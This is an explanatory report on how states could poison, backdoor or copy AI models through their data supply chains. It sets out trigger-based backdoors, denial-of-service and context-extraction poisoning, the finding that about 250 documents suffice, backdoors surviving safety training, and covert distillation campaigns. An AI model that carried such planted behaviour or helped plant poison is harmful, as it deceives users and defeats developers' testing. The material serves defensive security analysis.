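# Nation-state threats to AI training data and its supply chain

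## What is an AI data supply chain, and who can reach it?

An AI data supply chain consists of the sources, companies, tools and storage systems that data passes through before and after it shapes an AI model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the chain begins with websites, books and computer code. The data then passes through archives, filters and cloud storage, and paid human writers add to it. After release, more data arrives through updates and web searches. Much of this chain is outside the developer's control, so a government that wants to bias, sabotage or copy another country's AI systems could target a website, a contractor or a storage provider without touching the developer's own network. Establishing that a government has done so requires evidence from particular cases, which a successful laboratory attack does not provide.

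### From web page to chatbot

A model's training data can include a regional newspaper's online article about a dam and a pharmacist's paid answer to a question about combining two medicines. The two reach the model by different routes.

Someone has to collect the article first. The developer may send out its own crawler (a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds), buy a licence from the newspaper, or use a copy that somebody else has already made. Very often that copy comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has offered a free archive of the web since 2007. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) call it the foundation of most datasets for pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They say it underlies the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM.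 All three work for Common Crawl and so have an interest in the claim, but the published descriptions of open models' training data support it. Outsiders have little to check it against for closed commercial models.

Common Crawl's crawler captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between 7 and 20 August 2026, and 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Software selects the pages, with no editor involved. It builds each month's list from addresses it already has, ranks sites by harmonic centrality (roughly, how few links separate a site from the rest of the web) and limits how many pages it takes from each.

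Paris and colleagues model the result as repeated draws from an urn. A core of well-linked addresses comes up in every draw. The rest form a shell, where each page survives from one crawl to the next with probability α and each crawl captures a share c of the pages still online. On those assumptions, the crawler captures a shell page cα/(1−α) times on average over the page's life. With made-up values of α = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the average is 4.5 captures. Newspapers take articles down or go out of business, but someone who wants a page copied can keep it online, which pushes α towards 1 and increases the number of captures.

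Most of what a crawler collects never reaches a model. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) covers seven large open datasets built on Common Crawl, all processed in the same four steps. Software extracts the text from each page's code, simple rules remove unwanted languages and very short pages, another pass deletes duplicates, and a classifier (a small model that sorts documents) keeps what resembles high-quality text. For *Dolma* (2024), an open dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the first pass alone cut the Common Crawl material from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes.

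*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer breakdown for academic PDFs. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute that publishes full details of how it builds its models. The institute started with 238 million documents. Text extraction reduced these to 160 million, removing near-duplicates to 156 million, a privacy screen to 148 million and a final round of quality rules to 108 million. None of these steps checks whether a document is true. The privacy screen used Gemma, a family of models from Google, so the selection of documents depended partly on an outside company's product.

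The surviving text goes into a data lake, a large central store that holds raw and processed data for many uses, often on rented servers. Common Crawl keeps its files on Amazon's cloud and has put some of them, as an experiment, on Hugging Face, a public repository for models and datasets. Engineers sample unevenly from the store to make a training mix. Ettinger and colleagues had over 9 trillion tokens and wanted a mix of about 6 trillion. Within each topic, they dropped the web text that scored lowest for quality and repeated the best up to seven times. A document's share of the archive can therefore be a poor guide to its weight in training.

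Pretraining runs the model over this mix and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to make it better at predicting the next token. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion more in a shorter stage called midtraining, which used more carefully chosen material. According to the team's breakdown, well over half of the midtraining mix was synthetic, meaning that other models or programs had generated it. The mix included reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and from QwQ, a model by the Chinese firm Alibaba. The builders of those models are therefore suppliers to Olmo 3, though nothing about this is sinister.

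The pharmacist's answer enters later, in post-training, where developers shape how the model behaves. She is recruited by a labelling vendor, a firm that supplies people to write, rate or annotate training data. The vendor sends her the question with instructions, perhaps has a second person check her work, and delivers it to the developer. The developer can use her answer in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate examples. If she instead ranks two of the model's answers, her choice is used in preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer she preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Olmo 3 went through the stages in this order, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for an open model built on AMD's chips. Post-training took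 about nine of the 56 days needed for the larger Olmo 3 model. One answer from the pharmacist probably influences the model more in post-training than one web page does in pretraining, though how much more depends on the training recipe.

Once a model is trained, some developers keep its weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and get answers back. Others post the weights for anyone to download. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model distributed on Hugging Face behind a gate that records each user's assent to the rules and lets the developers reach deployers with updates. This is one example of a model-update channel, meaning any route by which new weights, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), software or training data reach a model already in use.

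The dam article may also reach users through a chatbot's web search. When someone asks a question, the chatbot fetches pages and composes its answer from them. This retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A page published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon, and it stops doing so when the search index drops it. An article takes longer to enter a model through pretraining, and developers have no comparably simple way to remove it afterward.

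### Two maps of the same chain

Governments and analysts have tried to map the whole AI supply chain. Guidance that Australia's government first issued in October 2025, with agencies from seven other countries including the United States, Britain and Japan, divides it into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The guidance lists risks and countermeasures for each.

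*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, leaves out people and computing hardware and divides the data side more finely. It lists seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures (the layout through which data flows inside a model), model weights, APIs, and software development kits (ready-made code that connects an app to a model). Sherman acknowledges that APIs and development kits are not data, but includes them because data passes through them.

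For an organisation buying an AI system, the Australian-led list is probably more useful than Sherman's, since it covers chips and contractors. Sherman wrote his to counter what he sees as a habit in Washington of focusing on one component at a time, which was the quantity of training data seven or eight years ago and has lately been the theft of weights. His best addition is testing data, the examples a developer uses to check a finished model. An attacker who can alter both the tests and the training set can hide the damage. The Australian-led guidance also raises this danger but doesn't list tests as a separate component.

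Neither list has a separate category for labelling vendors, retrieval or update channels. Vendors fit under third-party services, and Sherman mentions freelance labellers as a risk, but someone working only from the headings could easily overlook labelling vendors.

### Changing, stealing and withholding data

Security specialists sort attacks by what the attacker damages. Changing data damages its integrity, stealing it damages its confidentiality, and destroying it or keeping it from those who need it damages its availability.

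In data poisoning, the integrity attack that matters most for AI, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The effect may be broad, such as a slant in everything the model writes about one country, or it may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger. How much text an attacker needs for either effect is an empirical question. Poisoning that merely makes a model worse is also better classed as an integrity attack, because the attacker still changes data, though some security taxonomies list it under availability.

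Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, but stolen data can be useful in subtler ways. Sherman gives the hypothetical case of a government agency that tries out a vendor's model with its own test questions over a badly encrypted connection, and a foreign intelligence service that intercepts them. The service would then know what the agency checks for, and presumably also what it doesn't check for.

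Data can be withheld legally and without breaking into any system. Publishers send Common Crawl legal requests to leave their pages out, and Common Crawl publishes the full list of requests. A state can do something similar on a larger scale by limiting outbound data transfers. Sherman notes that China's limits have drawn attention from US policy analysts.

To find out whether somebody has changed a dataset, a developer needs provenance, a checkable record of where the data came from and what people have done to it since. Even an open project can inherit data through a long chain of earlier datasets. The Olmo team documented that the scientific preprints in Olmo 3's training data came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose compilers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama.

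Many developers document much less. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 releases that offered weights but little else, 23 met the criterion on the size of the training data, five met the criterion on how the developer acquired it, and one met the criterion on public datasets. Disclosure doesn't reliably improve over time. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and their proportions, but the later Llama reports in the audit have no equivalent. A release can fail a criterion even if it discloses some detail. The sample also contains no closed models, so the figures don't directly measure disclosure for the most widely used commercial systems.

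Provenance also has to cover what happened to the data before the supplier sent it. A checksum, a short code that changes whenever the file does, can prove that a dataset is the one the supplier sent, but not that the supplier's copy was sound. Sherman points out that integrity controls on scraped text catch tampering after collection but miss text that was poisoned before it was scraped.

### Four kinds of access

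An attacker's options depend heavily on which parts of the supply chain they can reach. An attacker who can only publish web pages is in the weakest position, but publishing is cheap and requires no break-in. Wanting to be in Common Crawl's archive is not unusual, and Common Crawl offers search marketers a free guide to staying visible in its crawl.

A supplier provides something that the developer deliberately takes in, such as an archive, a licensed text, a batch of ratings, cloud storage or a base model to build on. Anyone who uploads a dataset to a public repository becomes a supplier once a developer downloads it. Sherman asks whether third parties can upload whatever they like to university repositories. He also distinguishes suppliers who poison data on purpose from those whose poor security lets somebody else do it.

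An insider works for the developer or has a contractor's account on its systems. An intruder has broken into the network of the developer or a supplier. These terms describe positions rather than types of people, so a state could hold several at once against the same target by running news sites, owning or pressuring a supplier, recruiting an employee and employing hackers. An intruder inside a labelling vendor gains roughly the same access as the vendor.

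| Stage | Web publisher | Supplier | Insider | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Own pages | Archives and texts it provides | Choice of sources | Source sites, crawler |
| Filtering and storage | No | Cloud service, filter models | Filter rules, stored files | Stored files |
| Labelling | No | Answers and ratings | Instructions, checks | Vendor's or developer's platform |
| Pretraining and post-training | Only text that survives filtering | Only through what it delivers | Data mix, training code | Data mix, training code |
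| Release and update | No | Repository, base model, adapters | Weights, update files | Weights, update files |
| Retrieval | Own pages | Search index | Search settings | Source sites, index |

The entries for insiders and intruders are upper limits. An employee can reach only what his permissions allow, and a hacker only the systems he has entered, and both risk leaving traces in access logs. A web publisher has far less reach but doesn't face these limits or this risk. Encryption and passwords don't stop him, because the developer's crawler, or Common Crawl's, fetches his page. He has to get past only the filters, which mostly check for language, duplication and quality. A supplier has legitimate access from the start, and the developer usually knows the supplier's name, but not necessarily those of its own suppliers.

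## What could a state gain by attacking it, and what holds it back?

A state could attack another country's AI data supply chain to shift a model's answers, plant a backdoor, make the model worse or copy it. These aims require different kinds of access and take different amounts of time to produce results. They also differ in how easily the attacker can tell whether the attack worked, and an attacker that can't tell has no way to correct a failure.

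### Shifting what a model says

A government that wants foreign chatbots to describe a disputed island as its territory can try just by publishing web pages. Some researchers suspect that the Russian-linked Pravda network of news sites is already trying something similar with the war in Ukraine.

The government gets results fastest through retrieval, and it can check them the same day by asking the chatbot about the island and seeing whether the answer links to its pages. Pretraining probably takes at least several months, because the developer first has to train and release a new model.

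The feedback from pretraining is also worse. The government can ask the old and new models the same questions, but the models will differ in many ways besides whether they were trained on the pages it planted. It can't retrain the same model without those pages, as a laboratory would.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), explains why a government might poison data. Poisoned data can reach people through a chatbot or an analyst's software even if they never see the page it came from, whereas propaganda works only on people who see it.

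### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor requires more control, since the attacker has to teach the model to respond to a particular trigger with a particular behaviour. A web publisher can attempt this, but a labelling vendor's employee or someone who uploads a ready-made model to a public repository has a more direct route.

A state may wait years to benefit from an attack. Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning as a way to prepare for a conflict in advance, using a trigger that never occurs in peacetime. The attacker can test a public model by sending it the trigger, but each test leaves a record with the developer. If the model is inside a defence ministry, the attacker can't test it and may not learn when the ministry replaces it.

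Hershkovitz also argues that dormant backdoors weaken deterrence, because a defender can't threaten retaliation for an attack it hasn't noticed. That is true, but the secrecy limits the attacker too. A government that threatened to use a backdoor would prompt its rival to search for it or switch the model off. Backdoors therefore seem much better suited to surprise than to coercion.

### Making a rival's model worse

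General sabotage is probably the least promising of the four aims. Developers measure quality constantly during training, and if a model got noticeably worse, they could drop the suspect data or go back to an earlier copy. Damage limited to one language or skill is more likely to go unnoticed.

Hershkovitz cites a 2018 experiment on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can kill at the wrong dose. By his account, poisoned training data changed the dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%, and for a tenth of patients by 358.89%. The researchers attacked simple regression models, which fit a formula to patient records, and no patient received the altered doses. The experiment shows how badly a small medical model can fail, but it offers little evidence about how hard it would be to damage a large language model.

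Damage would appear after the next round of training, and an outsider would struggle to detect it. Companies rarely announce failed training runs, and a late release could have many causes other than an attack.

Hershkovitz argues that the mere suspicion of poisoning can lead officials to slow their decisions, overrule their software or abandon it. If he is right, a government could gain something with less effort by falsely claiming to have poisoned a model, since the developer would find the claim hard to disprove. He gives no case in which this has happened.

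### Copying the model

A thief can steal a model's weights, or take know-how from a labelling vendor, as the theft from the US firm Mercor showed. A customer with ordinary access can also copy a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a February 2026 post by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that leading labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over covertly distilling another developer's model.

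Distillation gives the attacker excellent feedback because it owns the student model, so it can test the result as soon as training ends and adjust the next batch of questions. Staheli (2026), in *Diane Staheli Testimony*, told a commission advising the US Congress on China that distillation and more efficient engineering partly make up for China's shortage of computing power. She considers it plausible that China will close much of the gap in practical uses of AI, even if it stays modestly behind on the hardest benchmarks.

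Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven labs based in China of harvesting Claude's outputs as training data. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. According to the company, they made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to help train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

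| Firm | Period in 2026 | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges |
| SenseTime | Not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
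| MiniMax | Not given | Resold access to US models through a shell company |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor ranking. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba's count spans three full months. The totals also can't be added to Anthropic's earlier ones. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, which overlaps with the later count.

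Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days.

Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, and it says it attributes the campaigns to particular labs with high confidence. It is less well placed to know what happened to the answers afterwards, though it may have seen some of that too, because by its account SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Outsiders have little means of checking the attributions, and Anthropic is a competitor with a policy agenda. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* notes that the June letter asked Congress to penalise the labs and close loopholes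 in chip controls. Anthropic is also not neutral on when copying becomes theft, because it is defending itself against music publishers who say it copied lyrics without a licence to train Claude. It argues that this was fair use.

Public replies to the accusations are limited. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic went on to accuse SenseTime in September. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) included no reply from the firms to the September allegations. Chinese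 officials have dismissed similar American complaints as an effort to suppress the country's AI industry, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*.

Anthropic's September account of distillation attributes the campaigns to companies. But the June letter also alleged that the Chinese government was complicit, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies that month, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports, and Alibaba is challenging the listing in court. The listing doesn't show that anyone in government ordered the copying.

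Some details in Anthropic's account suggest that the Chinese government wasn't running the operation. The requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude included surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with China's military, and DeepSeek forwarded work on a Chinese police database. A government running the operation would presumably have kept its own security data out of an American company's hands. NDTV Profit also relays a report by The Information, a US technology outlet, that China has opened investigations into both firms. The Chinese state could still benefit from the copying even if it didn't order it.

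### What states have that criminals lack

An intelligence service can fund a project that may produce nothing for five years. Criminals can also publish web pages, bribe employees and break into servers, but they need to make money fairly soon. This difference matters most for attacks on pretraining data and for backdoors, because the attacker has to wait a long time and gets poor feedback.

A government may also control news outlets and can direct them to publish the same account of an event. These outlets are long-established sites with many incoming links, which makes crawlers more likely to collect their pages, and they keep publishing whether or not anyone pays to read them. A criminal would have to build a comparable network from scratch.

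Legal power may be a state's largest advantage. A government can order a cloud company or labelling vendor on its territory to hand over data, forbid it to tell customers, and threaten anyone who refuses with prison or the loss of a licence. Ordering a firm to alter the data it supplies would be a bigger step, because a foreign customer who found out would probably stop buying from any firm in that country. None of the four poisoning cases in Hershkovitz's memorandum involves an order to alter data.

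Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from insiders recruited by an outside party to plant something subtle and lasting. He lists criminal syndicates and business rivals among the recruiters. States can offer an employee more than these groups can, and they have more ways to threaten one, including through relatives in the employee's home country.

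He also says that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and hackers who work alongside governments. He names none of the incidents, and his note cites technical papers, surveys and a law article. Neither of his examples of states working through proxies was an attack on an AI model's training data. They are NotPetya, which was destructive Russian military malware, and a campaign of slanted editing on Wikipedia.

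### Why a state might not bother

The first obstacle to poisoning training data is that the attacker doesn't know how much of the planted material a model will learn from, because commercial developers disclose little about their sources and filters. An attacker who publishes a thousand pages might get nine hundred of them into the training data, or none. Repeating the material in many places improves the odds, but it also makes the campaign easier to spot.

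A state would also struggle to target a single developer, because many developers draw on the same archives. A page written for one company's model may also end up in models built by its competitors or by universities. The attacker can narrow the effect by choosing a topic or language that matters mainly to the target, or by working through a supplier that serves only that developer. However, access to a supplier is much harder to get than a website.

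A state that poisons the public web may also harm its own country's models, because domestic labs train on the same pages. Its intelligence service could give those labs a list of pages to avoid, but every engineer who sees the list might leak it. Poisoning a foreign model could also affect domestic models through distillation. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, Qwen was trained on Claude's answers, so a Chinese operation that slanted Claude could have slanted Qwen too. A government that controls its domestic press might accept a slant it already prefers, but it would not want its country's models to write insecure code.

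These three limits follow from how the supply chain works, and nobody has measured how much they deter a real intelligence service. A recent case illustrates the last limit, that ordinary hacking is often easier. Anthropic's September report describes a hacking group whose methods and targets the company considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used phishing and stolen logins against Ukrainian and European targets. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. After several days of analysis, it knew the system's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product.

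Anthropic reports no attempt to poison the vision system. The hackers may not have needed to, because someone who has the software can look for its existing blind spots instead of creating one and waiting for the manufacturer to train it in. Sherman concludes that many of the risks to AI data are the same as the risks to any other data, and that familiar measures like encryption and access controls address them. Poisoning and backdoors are the two risks he says those measures don't adequately cover.

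The best strategic argument for poisoning is that it could reach systems hackers can't get into. Hershkovitz says that defence and intelligence agencies frequently take a public model and fine-tune it for classified work. An adversary that had corrupted the public model could then influence a system on a network it had never entered. Whether this works depends on how carefully the agency checks what it downloads and whether the poison survives the fine-tuning.

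### The military case

A target-recognition model labels what a camera or radar picks up. According to Hershkovitz, a poisoned model could overlook enemy forces, mistake friendly troops for hostile ones or consistently misclassify a type of equipment. The trigger for these errors might be a pattern painted on vehicles. An army could leave the pattern off while driving past an opponent's drones in peacetime, then paint it on the week before an invasion.

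For this to work, the attacker has to get mislabelled pictures into the training set. The model then has to detect the pattern at a distance, in dust and from a bad angle. The opponent's tests have to miss the flaw, the model has to be in service when the war starts, and no soldier or second sensor must catch the mistake. If each of these five conditions independently has a 70% chance of holding (a made-up figure), the attack works about 17% of the time.

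A patient state could try the same attack on ten different models. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 84%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a defender who discovered one would look for the others. Even so, a low chance of success per attempt protects less against a state than against a criminal who can try only once.

Laboratory evidence covers part of this chain. Hershkovitz cites a study in which a small sticker made vision models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Nobody had poisoned those models, so the study shows that vision models are brittle. *BadNets* (2017), by Gu and colleagues, which he cites elsewhere, shows that a physical trigger can work on a poisoned model. The researchers poisoned a road-sign model's training images so that a sticker caused the same error. However, they controlled the training data,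 and road signs are an easier test than camouflaged vehicles.

His other military scenarios are mostly conjecture. He suggests that a poisoned model for satellite images could mislead analysts for months because they have no independent way to check it. This seems too strong, because a person can look at the same image and another satellite can photograph the same place. He also suggests that a kind of radio interference present only in wartime could serve as a trigger. The idea is coherent, but he gives no example of anyone building such a trigger.

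An attack on a decision-support model, which forecasts needs or ranks threats for commanders, would be harder to notice. Hershkovitz describes a compromised model that sends supplies to the wrong places or schedules maintenance badly, with errors small enough to pass for the usual gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The warfarin experiment somewhat supports this, since it also involved a forecasting model and poisoned records. But an attacker would need access to a military's logistics data, and someone who could alter those records might do as much harm by changing the supply orders directly.

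The four cases he presents as real-world poisoning are the warfarin experiment, a research demonstration involving Wikipedia and a public image dataset, the Pravda network, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. None is military, and only the Pravda network has a link to a state. The memorandum is part of a project that Israel's cyber directorate and defence research directorate support, and it is more useful as a guide to defence planners' worries than as a record of what has happened.

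### China's warning

Chinese officials worry about poisoned data too. On 5 August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its official WeChat account that false information, fabricated stories and biased views were polluting AI training data and endangering national security (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, China Daily). This complaint covers careless or opinionated writing as well as sabotage, and because the ministry polices political speech, it may also count accurate foreign reporting as pollution.

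Global Times' *China’s Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution* reports the warning's most striking claim, that harmful output increases by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training data is false text. The headline names the wrong ministry, apparently by mistake. ORCA's *News in China*, a digest from an Indian research group, attributes the same 0.01% and "over 11 percent" figures to the Ministry of State Security.

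The figure remains unverified, and as quoted it is too vague to use. The 0.01% could be a share of documents or of tokens, and the two can differ widely if the false documents are unusually long or short. The 11.2% increase could be relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave 100 harmful answers in 1,000, the first would bring the total to about 111 and the second to 212. The quoted sentence also omits the size of the model, the subject of the false text and the definition of harm.

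Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026) reports that Chinese state security authorities issued another warning in April 2026. That same month, OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, summarised reports of a covert trade in China that feeds false data and backdoors into large models. The entry lists foreign interference as one factor that could worsen the problem, but the trade it describes is domestic.

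## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. This implied that large models had some protection, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write a fixed share of it. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have to supply 100 million tokens to poison a training set of 100 billion. Poisoning one as large as Olmo 3's would take 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each.

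Experiments since 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data, at least for simple backdoors. It is less clear how much text it takes to shift a model's opinions. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's efficiency as the relation between the amount of poison and the success rate, and its persistence as how well the effect survives later changes, such as further training on clean data. An attack on pretraining data needs both, because nearly every commercial chatbot goes through post-training before release.

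### Poison measured as a percentage

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models on poisoned data and then turned them into chatbots, which they say nobody had done before. The models came in five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each one on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma dataset and controlled 0.1% of those tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a form of preference tuning, to make the chatbots.

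The team tried four attacks, each on separate models. Three used a trigger. In the denial-of-service attack, the trigger made the model write gibberish. In context extraction, it made the model repeat the text it had been given, which might include a company's confidential instructions. In jailbreaking, it was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, had no trigger and affected every user. For example, it taught the model to prefer one brand of printer or to give the wrong answer when asked which of two rivers is longer.

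Three of the four attacks survived post-training. Models poisoned for denial of service answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, but were indistinguishable from clean models without the trigger. In models above one billion parameters, context extraction leaked more text than a hand-written attack could get from clean models. Belief manipulation consistently moved models towards the attacker's choices. Jailbreaking failed, as the trigger often made replies incoherent but not measurably less safe.

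Of the four attacks, belief manipulation is the closest to what a government would want in a dispute over an island, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative. They used 100 comparisons and wrote 50 versions of each question, training on 40 and testing on the other ten. The models therefore faced new wordings of questions they had already seen answered wrongly. The test didn't measure whether the slant carried over to questions the attacker hadn't thought of, which a government would also want.

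The team then repeated the denial-of-service attack with less and less poisoned data. The attack clearly persisted when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, or one million out of 100 billion. But because the team trained every model on the same amount of text, it couldn't determine whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data or the absolute amount.

### The 250-document result

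Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data.

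Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Every combination was repeated three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. They treated a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a visible breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

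The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share for the largest model is easy to work out:

- Poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- Share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens: 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is one token in about 619,000. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens. The poison rate fell by a factor of nearly 22 between the two, and the attack worked about as well. (The share of documents is a different figure, and depends on how long the clean ones are. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a made-up number, 250 would be about one document in a million.)

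Larger models learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues think this may offset the dilution of poisoned data in larger training sets. Another, simpler reason is probably that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it includes very few examples that contradict the poisoned ones.

The pattern held in the team's other experiments. The researchers taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They then used OpenAI's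 fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the German switch. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

For that last case they fitted a formula in which the success rate equals (2/n) raised to the power 0.9^β, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate towards 1. Dataset size barely matters in the formula, which reaches 80% at 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and at 37 when n is 100,000. The actual runs needed 50 to 90, so the formula is more useful for showing how the success rate changes with n and β than for predicting exact numbers. They warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation.

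The 250 figure isn't universal either. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at one learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) and 90 at another. Concentrating the poison also made it less efficient. When the researchers trained Pythia on batches made entirely of poison, the German switch took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 samples. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, and each batch provides only one. An attacker whose documents are scattered at random across a huge corpus wouldn't have this problem.

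### How far the result reaches

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. A state could use it to disable a chatbot on cue, but the victim would notice at once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

The result may be a poor guide for a state that wants to shift opinions. Little in the clean data contradicts a backdoor, but every accurate page about a river's length contradicts a false claim about it, and a bigger training set contains more of those pages. The amount of poison needed to change a belief could therefore grow with the amount of clean text, at least on well-covered topics. On a topic that few people write about, 250 documents might be a large share of the relevant training data. Souly and colleagues didn't test belief changes. Zhang's team did, but kept the amount of clean text fixed.

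Fendley's team notes that almost all published attacks add or alter text, and very few delete it. A government that can make newspapers take articles down could remove opposing text from the training data as well as add its own. There is little experimental evidence on what removing text would achieve.

The experiment's most obvious limit is its scale. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the experiment's 13-billion-parameter model. If 250 documents were still enough at that size, they would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. The number of documents needed stayed constant over a similar increase in training data within the experiment, so the extrapolation isn't absurd, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

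The researchers also placed the poison directly in the training set. A real attacker would first have to get it past quality filters, which are designed to remove text such as long runs of random tokens.

The team did not put its 72 models through post-training, and it says it did not demonstrate a complete attack. It did test whether the backdoor persisted in the models with the German switch. More pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. Simulated alignment training, in which the models learned to answer German questions in English, worked much faster. It cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 50 to 100 examples substantially weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

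This is only partly reassuring, because the simulated alignment trained the models against the same behaviour the researchers had planted. Developers' safety training already covers harmful requests, which may be why Zhang's jailbreak failed, but a developer has no reason to train against a behaviour it has never thought of. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that they survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger's team added the backdoors after pretraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about poisoned web text.

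### From planted text to an agent's actions

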